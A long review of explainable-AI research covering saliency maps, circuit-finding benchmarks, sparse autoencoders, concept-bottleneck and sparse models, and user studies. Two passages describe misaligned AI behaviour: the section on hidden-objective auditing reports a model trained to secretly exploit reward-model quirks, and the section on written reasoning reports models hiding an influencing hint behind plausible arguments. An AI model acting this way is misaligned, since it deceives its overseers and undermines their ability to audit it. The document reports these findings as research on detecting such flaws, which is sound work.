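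None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. As with the sepia photographs, a heat map can highlight the area but cannot show that the blur is the reason for the prediction.

The tag results apply only if the user has an image containing a tag and thinks to look there. Someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one. For these images, the researchers compared maps from the network that had learned the shortcut with maps from the normal network. On hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. They conclude that the maps would not alert the user. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but a real user has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

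Two other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it cannot detect a concept that nobody thinks to test. The other ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and it also needed a test image that contained the shortcut.

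The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5. People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave the faulty networks a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, so explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the networks. Among people who had been warned, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected the networks, with a median rating of 2.

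*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing explainers of any type in this setting. But the score also relies on comparing networks with and without the shortcut. This can show that the explanations contain a trace of the shortcut, but not that a person could find it with only one network and no hint.

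Planted shortcuts let researchers measure both an explainer's misses and its false alarms, which scrambling does not. But they reveal only one part of what the network does. A network that switches its answer in 85 per cent of cases when a tag appears is relying on one strong, simple cue. An ordinary network may combine many weak cues, which a method that finds a strong one might miss.

### Networks compiled from programs

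Some researchers have built networks whose whole algorithm is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or symbol in its input, and two kinds of layer take turns reading from these lists and adding to them. Attention layers move information between lists, and MLP layers process each list separately.

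One of their programs calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler first breaks the program into steps. One step marks each symbol 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. This step uses only one position at a time, so it becomes an MLP layer. The next step averages the marks over all the positions so far and becomes an attention layer. The compiler then reserves a separate place for each variable in each position's list of numbers and fills in the weights. The finished network uses 14 numbers per position, 12 for the input and one each for the mark and the running fraction. Each number has a known meaning, so a compiled transformer is about as close to a glass-box model as a transformer can get.

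The tidiness of a compiled network also makes it unrealistic. Most of its weights are zero, and no two variables are stored in the same place. Trained networks seem to represent far more features than they have numbers to hold them, by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Explanation methods that work on a compiled network might depend on its tidiness.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms with weights that look like those of ordinary networks. They assigned each step of a program to a particular component and trained the network to respond correctly when they replaced that component's activity with its activity on another input. For example, if the network reads "xacx" but the component that marks each "x" is given its activity on "axaa" (0, 1, 0, 0), the output should change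 to 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. An earlier version of this training let other parts of the network interfere with the answer, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty whenever a swap in an unassigned component changed the output.

Researchers can use these networks to test methods that look for a circuit, which *CircuitKIT* (2026) defines as the part of a network that is causally responsible for a specific behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tried five such methods on 16 of the networks and measured how well each separated the true circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and restores those that matter, did better than three of the others. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and did poorly. A version that uses integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

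Plain gradients can miss a component inside a network, just as they can miss an input feature. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks until they passed every swap test. This training may explain some of the failure of plain gradients.

ACDC usually found circuits more accurately in the compiled networks than in the trained ones, so success on compiled networks overstates how well a method will do on others. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a minimum standard, since a method that cannot find the circuit in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to find one in a large language model. A method that passes may still fail on a language model, because each InterpBench network carries out a single algorithm, while a language model does many things with the same weights.

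In an ordinary network, where nobody knows the true circuit, researchers judge a proposed one by its faithfulness. They disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. In InterpBench, where the true circuits are known, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the true circuit with its average, and accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. By the usual test, some true circuits would have looked incomplete, because replacing so many parts at once puts the network into a state that no real input produces. *CircuitKIT* notes that the choice of replacement can even reverse the ranking of methods, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the circuits found also depend on how researchers divide the network into parts and select connections.

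Results on real language models are nevertheless fairly consistent with those on InterpBench. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. Methods that score connections by attribution and methods that learn which components to switch off were best at locating circuits. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a form of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients has the best average score on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped.

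### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

A circuit shows which components matter but not what they represent. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers try to break the activity of a whole layer into features that each mean one thing. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps:

z = f(Wₑₙ꜀ x + bₑₙ꜀)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the layer's activity for one word, a list of n numbers. The first step converts x into a much longer list z, in which the function f sets most entries to zero. The second step produces x̂, an approximation of x, by adding one direction for each active feature, scaled by that feature's entry in z. Training adjusts both steps to make x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for one layer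 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with about 80 to 320 active at a time.

Like an additive model, x̂ is a sum of one term per feature, but it reconstructs activity inside the network rather than the prediction, and later layers can combine the features in any way. The features also have no names, so researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's score.

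Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the logic of the 2018 checks to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to about 7 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The features of the random copies often had description scores close to those of the trained models. The gap was clear in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

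Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe and predict, and it can exist without any training because a random network still processes the same word in the same way each time. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas, but the usual scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, though they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

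Other evidence suggests that the problem lies partly with the scores. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a different method to find features in three language models, then repeated the search on untrained copies. It looked for 175 features in each untrained copy and detected none in two copies and 11 in the third. An open-ended search found only one candidate, which responded to an incoherent set of words including "widely", "itched" and "installed". A method can therefore pass the random-network test, although passing has the same limited meaning as it does for saliency maps.

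Korznikov and colleagues randomized the sparse autoencoder instead of the model. In one variant, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting direction throughout training. The table compares this variant with ordinary sparse autoencoders.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activity's variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
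| Identifying a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row tests whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while it still states that people in Paris speak French. A "near random" direction only needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so it could have a learned component of up to 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance rebuilt dropped to 0.58 and the fact-editing score to about 0.6, so training the directions does improve both. But the fixed version still identified concepts almost as well as the trained one. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

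Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test in which the true features were known. They invented 3,200 features, packed them into lists of 100 numbers and generated artificial activity in which about 20 were active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs of sparse autoencoder reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. Yet the best design, TopK, recovered only 43 per cent of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity well whether it has found nearly all of the true features or very few. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. The researchers present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not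 as a verdict on the tools themselves.

Another way to check a feature is to retrain the tool and see whether the feature returns. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the random starting point. On average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features came back either nearly always or hardly ever. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct the layer's activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to fragments of spelling or punctuation, though as a group they covered much the same region of the activity in each run. The same region can evidently be divided into features in several ways, just as two equally accurate GAMs can have different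 curves. A sparse autoencoder is also a separate model of the network's activity, so even a stable feature might only reflect how the autoencoder works.

Sparse autoencoders have shown no clear advantage in other tests either. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than the network's raw units for locating a known variable inside a language model. A supervised method, which starts from the variable and searches for where the network stores it, did best. Like TCAV, however, it requires the user to already know what to look for. The benchmarks are also in doubt. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measured the same autoencoders repeatedly during training and found that some scores fell as training continued.

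### Looking for a hidden objective

These tests mostly measure an explanation tool on its own. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could use such tools to find a flaw they did not know about. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models. A reward model is a program that grades a language model's answers during training, and it can have exploitable quirks. The language model first learned about a list of these quirks from invented documents, and was then trained further with rewards for exploiting some of them. It also began exploiting others on the list. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

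Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

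This result is more encouraging than the 2022 study of image shortcuts because nobody had told the successful teams what to look for. However, they knew they were taking part in an audit, and the objective given to the model had left traces in its training documents. The exercise also cannot show how much the explanation tools contributed, because all the successful teams had both the weights and the data, and could have found the objective by reading suspicious documents rather than by interpreting the network. Most people who use a commercial language model have the same access as the fourth team.

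### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can read this text as an explanation. Unlike a heat map, which is produced afterwards, the text can be part of the computation, because the model generates its answer with the reasoning as input. But the network's layers also do a great deal of calculation that does not appear in the text. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, note that it remains unclear whether a model's output is faithful to the reasoning it gives.

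Researchers often test this with a small version of the planted shortcut. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably drove the answer, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. They have to repeat the question enough times to rule out a switch that would have happened without the hint.

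Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models often leave the hint out of their written reasoning. They may instead give an ordinary-looking argument for C, which a reader could find persuasive. How often this happens depends on the model and the kind of hint, so a single rate would not describe written reasoning in general.

An explanation that omits a hint that changed the model's answer is incomplete on that question, but one that mentions the hint may still misdescribe how much it mattered. The test also covers only influences that researchers can add and remove. If a model favours an answer because of a pattern it absorbed in training, researchers cannot ask the question without that influence and check whether the answer changes.

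## Deep networks built to be read like glass-box models

The explanation methods tested so far all start from a network built only to predict well. Another option is to build the network so that people can read at least part of its calculation directly. The best-known argument for this is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

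Rudin's main point is that any explanation simpler than the black box it explains must be wrong somewhere, and its reader doesn't know where. If it agreed with the black box on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and people could use it instead. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong for one defendant or patient in ten. Rudin also objects that a saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network used. In one of her examples, the map explaining why a photograph might be labelled "husky" looks much like the map explaining why the same photograph might be labelled "flute".

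Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. She argues that simple and complicated models usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables with meaningful columns. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. On data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well.

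An explanation can be incomplete without being false. A gradient correctly describes how a network responds to tiny changes in its input, even though it doesn't reproduce the whole network. This is a fair answer to the claim that explanations must be wrong, but it helps only readers who know which question the explanation addresses, and many of the data scientists described earlier did not.

The more common reply is that images and text need deep networks. Enouen and Liu's results support this, since GAMs were far less accurate than ordinary networks on bird photographs. Rudin's policy would allow a deep network in such a case, because no equally accurate readable model exists. But she does not accept that the network has to be a black box, and she helped develop one of the image networks described below.

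### Accuracy on tables

The heart-disease study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues is a recent test of Rudin's claim about tables. It compared ten models by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random person who has had a heart attack higher than one who has not. With all 39 survey answers, every model scored about 0.89, as other studies of this survey had found. But two of the answers, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, leaked the outcome, because doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack. Without those answers, every model's score dropped by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The table shows seven of the ten models.

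| Model | Kind | AUROC without the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Tabular foundation model | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8439 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 0.8432 |
| EBM | Glass-box | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | Glass-box | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 | Tabular foundation model | 0.8395 |

A tabular foundation model learns from many other tables, then makes predictions for a new one without further training. TabICL, one such model, was ahead of the EBM by 0.001, but it took 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, compared with a tenth of a second for the EBM. The choice of features mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model.

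The result is less general than it looks. Logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model, so this survey evidently contains few complicated patterns for a larger model to exploit. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 standard models on 65 smaller tables. A newer version of TabPFN predicted best, and the models whose printed form was easiest to read, such as linear regression and very small trees, ranked far lower. The paper compared ranks, which don't show how large the differences were. The EBM also predicted well on these tables, so Rudin's claim holds up better for EBMs than for the simplest glass-box models.

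Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tried to repair a fault by editing the EBM. With one cut-off for everybody, the EBM detected a smaller share of women's heart attacks than of men's, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term involving sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other answers still carried some information about sex. Also adjusting the model's constant for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked equally well and can be applied to a black box, so the EBM's advantage was that anyone could inspect the edit, as with the asthma term.

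### Models that AI agents can read

Singh and colleagues mainly wanted models that AI agents could read. Agents now do a lot of data analysis, and they may find a page of graphs harder to use than a person does. The researchers therefore had coding agents write hundreds of new kinds of regression model for tables and keep a record of what worked. Each model had to predict well and print a short text description of itself. A language model then read only this text and answered questions, such as what the regression model would predict for a given input or which feature mattered most. The readability score was the share of questions it answered correctly.

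The score therefore measures simulatability for a language model. No people took part, and Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results would apply to people. The ordinary EBM, for example, passed only 49 per cent of the tests in one comparison, partly because its curves are printed as long lists of numbers, whereas a person would see them as graphs.

The search worked by this measure. One new model, HingeEBM, scored 71 per cent on the tests and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, which scored 17 per cent. Four AI systems also wrote better data analyses when they had the new models. The gains ranged from 8 to 73 per cent on 13 datasets and were largest for the weakest systems. Another language model graded the analyses against work by human experts.

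But some of the new models had an unfair advantage because they printed answers to the 43 questions that guided the search, which the researchers discovered by using 157 other questions. Several of the models that didn't do this give only approximate explanations of themselves. HingeEBM, for example, prints one slope for each feature but predicts with a more precise curve. Suppose the real curve for schooling rises by 3 a year for ten years and is flat for the next ten. A printed slope of 1.5 a year gives the right total over 20 years but is wrong for every year. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here, since people could have read the exact model instead.

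### Neural additive models

The neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the smallest step from a GAM towards a deep network. It is a GAM that uses a small neural network for each feature's curve. Training adjusts all the networks together. To read the model, one plots each network's output over the range of its feature.

A neural additive model's plots are exact, as in any GAM. Each of its small networks takes one input, so a curve shows everything the network does, and readers don't need to interpret its weights, which are unintelligible. On tabular data, neural additive models are about as accurate as EBMs. Like any GAM, they cannot represent interactions between inputs, which is a much more serious limitation with images.

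Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show this. Suppose each is either dark (0) or bright (1), and the model should score an edge, where the pixels differ, higher than a plain patch, where they match. An additive model gives the two edges the scores f₁(1) + f₂(0) and f₁(0) + f₂(1), and the two plain patches f₁(0) + f₂(0) and f₁(1) + f₂(1). Both pairs of scores have the same total, so the model cannot score both edges higher than both plain patches, whatever curves it learns. A pairwise term would fix this example, but recognizing a wing takes patterns of many pixels that can appear anywhere in the image. Networks for images therefore need to combine pixels first, and the designs below are meant to make a later stage readable instead.

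### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, presented in 2019 in *This Looks Like That*, classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid, typically 7 by 7, with a list of numbers for each position. The model also stores a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same length. For bird photographs it had ten for each of 200 species. It measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and every position in the grid, and converts it into a similarity score:

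s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.7. The model keeps the best score for each prototype, then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. Training also moves each prototype onto the nearest patch of a real training picture of its species. The model can then explain a prediction by showing pairs of patches, such as a patch of the new photograph next to the patch of a known cardinal that it resembles.

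The final sum is exact, and so is the link from each prototype to a training picture. But the network that produces the grid, and so determines what counts as similar, is as opaque as any other. Each position in the grid can also depend on much of the photograph, so the patch displayed is only roughly the area the model used. In the 2019 tests, networks with prototypes were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without them, and some were more accurate.

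A weakness of this design is that the network can represent two patches similarly for reasons no viewer would guess. If it matches a bird's red head to a prototype with a red head, a viewer will assume the colour explains the match, but the network may be responding to a blurred background or the texture left by image compression. If so, it could reject a sharper photograph of the same head and accept a brown head with similar blur.

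Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that adding noise too faint for people to see could make ProtoPNet match parts of birds that look nothing alike. They designed the noise to cause such matches, so the experiment does not show how often bad matches arise in normal use. However, JPEG compression, which is routine, could also mislead the network. The display includes no warning in either case. In tests with people, viewers' similarity ratings often differed from the network's.

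### Concept bottleneck models

In 2020, Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which use named concepts instead of example patches. One network estimates a list of human-chosen concepts from a picture, such as whether a bird has black wings or a hooked beak. A second model predicts the species from that list alone. If the second model is linear, each concept adds a known amount to each species' score, as a column does in a linear model of a table. A user who sees that the network got the beak wrong can correct that entry and get a new prediction.

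The step from concepts to prediction is exact, but how the network gets from pixels to concepts remains opaque. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training data, which meant 112 attributes for the bird photographs. The loss of accuracy depended on how Koh and colleagues trained the model. An ordinary network misclassified about 17.5 per cent of the birds, compared with about 20 per cent for the bottleneck model when they trained both parts together and 24 per cent when they trained each part separately on the correct labels. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

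Training both parts together can lead the first network to put extra information into the concepts, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a unit named "wing colour" should estimate the probability that a bird's wings are black, and two species both have black wings. The unit could give 0.95 for species A and 0.85 for species B because their beaks differ. Both are good estimates for black wings, but the second model can use the difference to separate the species perfectly by calculating 100 × (wing colour) − 90, which gives +5 for species A and −5 for species B.

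The explanation would then give wing colour as the deciding factor between two species with the same wing colour. Its arithmetic is right, but the name is misleading. Corrections also stop working as intended. If a user looking at species B sees that the wings are plainly black and changes 0.85 to 1, the score becomes +10 and the model switches to the wrong species.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would stop extra information from leaking through the values in between, but the model would lose any accuracy it gained from that information. Training the two parts separately avoids rewarding the first network for leakage, but its confidence about wings may still vary with the species, and the second model can learn to use that variation. Leakage may therefore account for some of the difference between 20 and 24 per cent error. If it does, the more accurate model's labels are less trustworthy.

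Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a unit, and semantically faithful if the unit's description is accurate. An explanation affected by leakage is still causally faithful but no longer semantically faithful. A GAM trained on tabular data hardly has this problem, because a column called "age" contains only ages.

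### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Nobody can list all the concepts that a language model needs, so designs for generating text or images add unnamed units to capture whatever the named concepts miss. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, appears to be the largest language model trained this way so far. It has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first model that lets users trace any token it generates to the input, to understandable concepts and to training data.

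Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs used a separate program to divide the model's training text into short passages and tag them with concepts from a library of more than 33,000. To check the library's labels, they showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked how well various labels fitted. Labels written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, and those written by other people averaged 3.50.

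In an ordinary transformer, a final linear layer turns the list of numbers at each position, h, into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of directions for named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The part u is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score splits in the same way. The token "goal" might get 4 points from a football concept, 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at each position.

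The concepts and the remainder add up exactly to h because the remainder is defined as whatever is left after subtracting the concepts. This would be true even if the concepts were random directions, so it doesn't show that the explanation is good. That depends on how large the remainder is and whether the concepts are named correctly.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the scores on average, a figure that includes the unnamed concepts. The calculation ignores plus and minus signs, which can make the remainder look less important than it is. If named concepts add 6, unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' share is 11/12, or 92 per cent, yet half of the final score of 2 comes from the remainder. The developers could have removed the remainder entirely, but in their trials this reduced the model's capability too much.

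A language model compared each concept's label with the tokens that the concept promotes most strongly, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. This check would catch a completely wrong label but could miss leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Such a concept could promote all the expected sports words and still get a high rating. For part of training, they fed the correct concept labels forward in place of the model's own estimates, which discourages leakage. They phased this out by the end because correct labels aren't available when people use the model.

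Everything before the split is an ordinary transformer, and the concept module makes up only about 4 per cent of the weights. A reader can see that the football concept raised the score for "goal" but not why the model classified the passage as being about football. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the worry that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The developers' own tests give this worry some support. If a concept's direction drives the model, adding that direction should make the model write about the concept. When the developers tried this late in the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the directions were added. They then trained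 the model to respond to the added directions, and the average presence of the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. This made the concepts better controls, but because the developers had to teach the response, it is weak evidence that the concepts had been guiding the model all along.

Steerling-8B eases one problem with explaining inputs, which is how to represent a missing word. The model is trained to fill in blanks, so a blank can stand for the missing word and still be the kind of input it was trained on, unlike a grey patch in a photograph. Its input scores are integrated gradients measured from a blank to the actual word. They are still subject to the limits proved for that method, and the model was not trained on the points between a blank and a word.

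The loss in ability from adding a concept module is hard to isolate. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 for six older open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and their data and designs also differed. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that it reduces ability by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale.

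In the same experiments, all four interpretability measures improved as the models grew. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger model has more room to keep concepts apart and more data clarifies what each concept means. Improvement with size would be an important result, since people usually expect larger networks to be harder to read. But the measures cover only the concept module. During the training of Steerling-8B itself, the match between concepts and labels peaked in the first third of the main run and then declined slightly.

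### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, rather than naming concepts in advance. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, so people can follow a calculation from one unit to the next.

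To find the circuit for a simple task, the researchers removed as many units as they could while the model still did the task well. They removed a unit by fixing it at its average activity. One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Averaged over a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with similar overall performance.

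Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. One model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth, and it did. A heat map over the brackets would not have shown the averaging.

The connections in these circuits are the model's real weights, so readers can study the computation directly, without a second model such as a sparse autoencoder. But people still have to search for a circuit for each task and work out what its units mean. The researchers chose simple tasks, and most of what the models do remains unexplained. Tests on InterpBench also showed that holding removed units at their average activity can give misleading results.

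Weight-sparse models increase the computing power needed far more than any other design here. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one of similar ability. They also found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Steerling-8B. They have begun to train sparse models linked to an existing ordinary model, so that people could read the sparse one to learn about the ordinary one, but that would again require evidence that the two compute the same thing.

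## Experiments on whether people understand the model being explained

The faithfulness tests described so far compare an explanation with a model without anyone having to read the explanation. To test understanding, researchers have to ask people to do something with the model, such as predict its next answer. The most direct way to check whether results for glass-box models carry over to deep networks is to give people a simple model and a deep one for the same task. Two teams did this with a public collection of hotel reviews, half of them fake.

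The collection has 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 reviews that crowd workers wrote about imagined stays. People classify about 60 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and nearly 90 per cent for models. The task has an advantage over the income table because participants start with few useful beliefs of their own, so someone who does well has probably learned something from the model.

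### Highlighted words from a linear model and from BERT

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, trained a linear model and BERT, a deep language model, on these reviews. The linear model is a glass box because it gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It classified 86.3 per cent of the test reviews correctly, and BERT classified 90.9 per cent.

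Each participant judged 20 reviews in which the ten most important words were highlighted, without seeing the model's answer. For the linear model, the highlights came from its own weights. Words that counted towards "genuine" were green, words that counted towards "fake" were red, and larger weights had darker colours. For BERT, some participants saw LIME highlights in the same two colours. Others saw highlights based on attention, the weights BERT's last layer uses to gather information from the words. Attention weights are never negative, so these highlights were all blue and did not show which answer a word counted towards. Half of the participants worked through ten training examples first. The 480 participants were split evenly across the resulting six conditions.

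With or without training, people spotted fake reviews most accurately with the linear model's highlights, less accurately with LIME and least accurately with attention. The linear model was therefore more helpful than the deep network, although its own predictions were less accurate. Even the best group reached only about 70 per cent accuracy.

Attention may have come last because its highlights lacked red and green. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues kept the linear model and changed only the help people received after training. People got about 60 per cent right without highlights, and single-colour highlights made no reliable difference, but red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70 per cent. The comparison with LIME is fairer because it used the same two colours. But the model and the kind of explanation both differed, so that comparison cannot show whether people would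 have done as well with a more faithful explanation of BERT.

It also measured how well people spotted fake reviews, not how well they understood the model. With red and green highlights, a participant could guess the model's answer by counting the colours. Anyone who worked out the linear model's answer every time would have scored about 86 per cent, so participants either did not do this or did it badly.

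The linear model's highlights may have been easier to learn from because they were more consistent. Lai and colleagues cite their 2019 comparison, *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, which found that explanations of deep text models were less consistent than those of simple ones. The linear model's important words also came from a narrower set. In a linear model, "Chicago" has the same weight in every review. LIME fits a new model to each review, so a word's weight can change from one review to the next.

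"Chicago" counted strongly towards "fake", apparently because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name particular places in it. Few readers would guess this from a red highlight. Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering students who had tried the task. All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why those words mattered, and one said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason for those words". The students then made up reasons to help them remember, much as Kaur and colleagues' participants had made up stories about income.

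### Editing reviews to lower the model's confidence

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used the same reviews to test whether people understood the model itself. Its 173 participants each spent about 90 minutes with either a linear model (87.8 per cent accurate) or BERT (89.8 per cent accurate). For each review, they first guessed whether the model would call it genuine or fake, then had three minutes to edit it so that the model became less confident in its answer. The edits could not change what the review conveyed about the stay. For example, participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not add a complaint about the staff.

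The screen showed the model's answer and confidence after every change, so a typical participant saw how the model responded to about 225 different texts. The screen also highlighted important words during the 20 training reviews. The 10 test reviews, one after every two training reviews, had no highlights, so people had to use what they had learned.

Two groups received explanations of BERT that came from a student model. To make the student, the researchers collected 13,700 more hotel reviews, recorded BERT's answer to each and trained a linear model to reproduce those answers. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2 per cent of them. Both groups saw words highlighted according to the student's weights, and one group also saw a list of the 20 cue words that counted most towards each answer. The table shows each group's results. The second and third columns of numbers cover only the test reviews.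 The guesses also cover the training reviews, because people always guessed before they saw an explanation.

| Model and explanation | Model's answers guessed correctly | Drop in confidence (points) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear model, its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
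| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, linear student | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, linear student and cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

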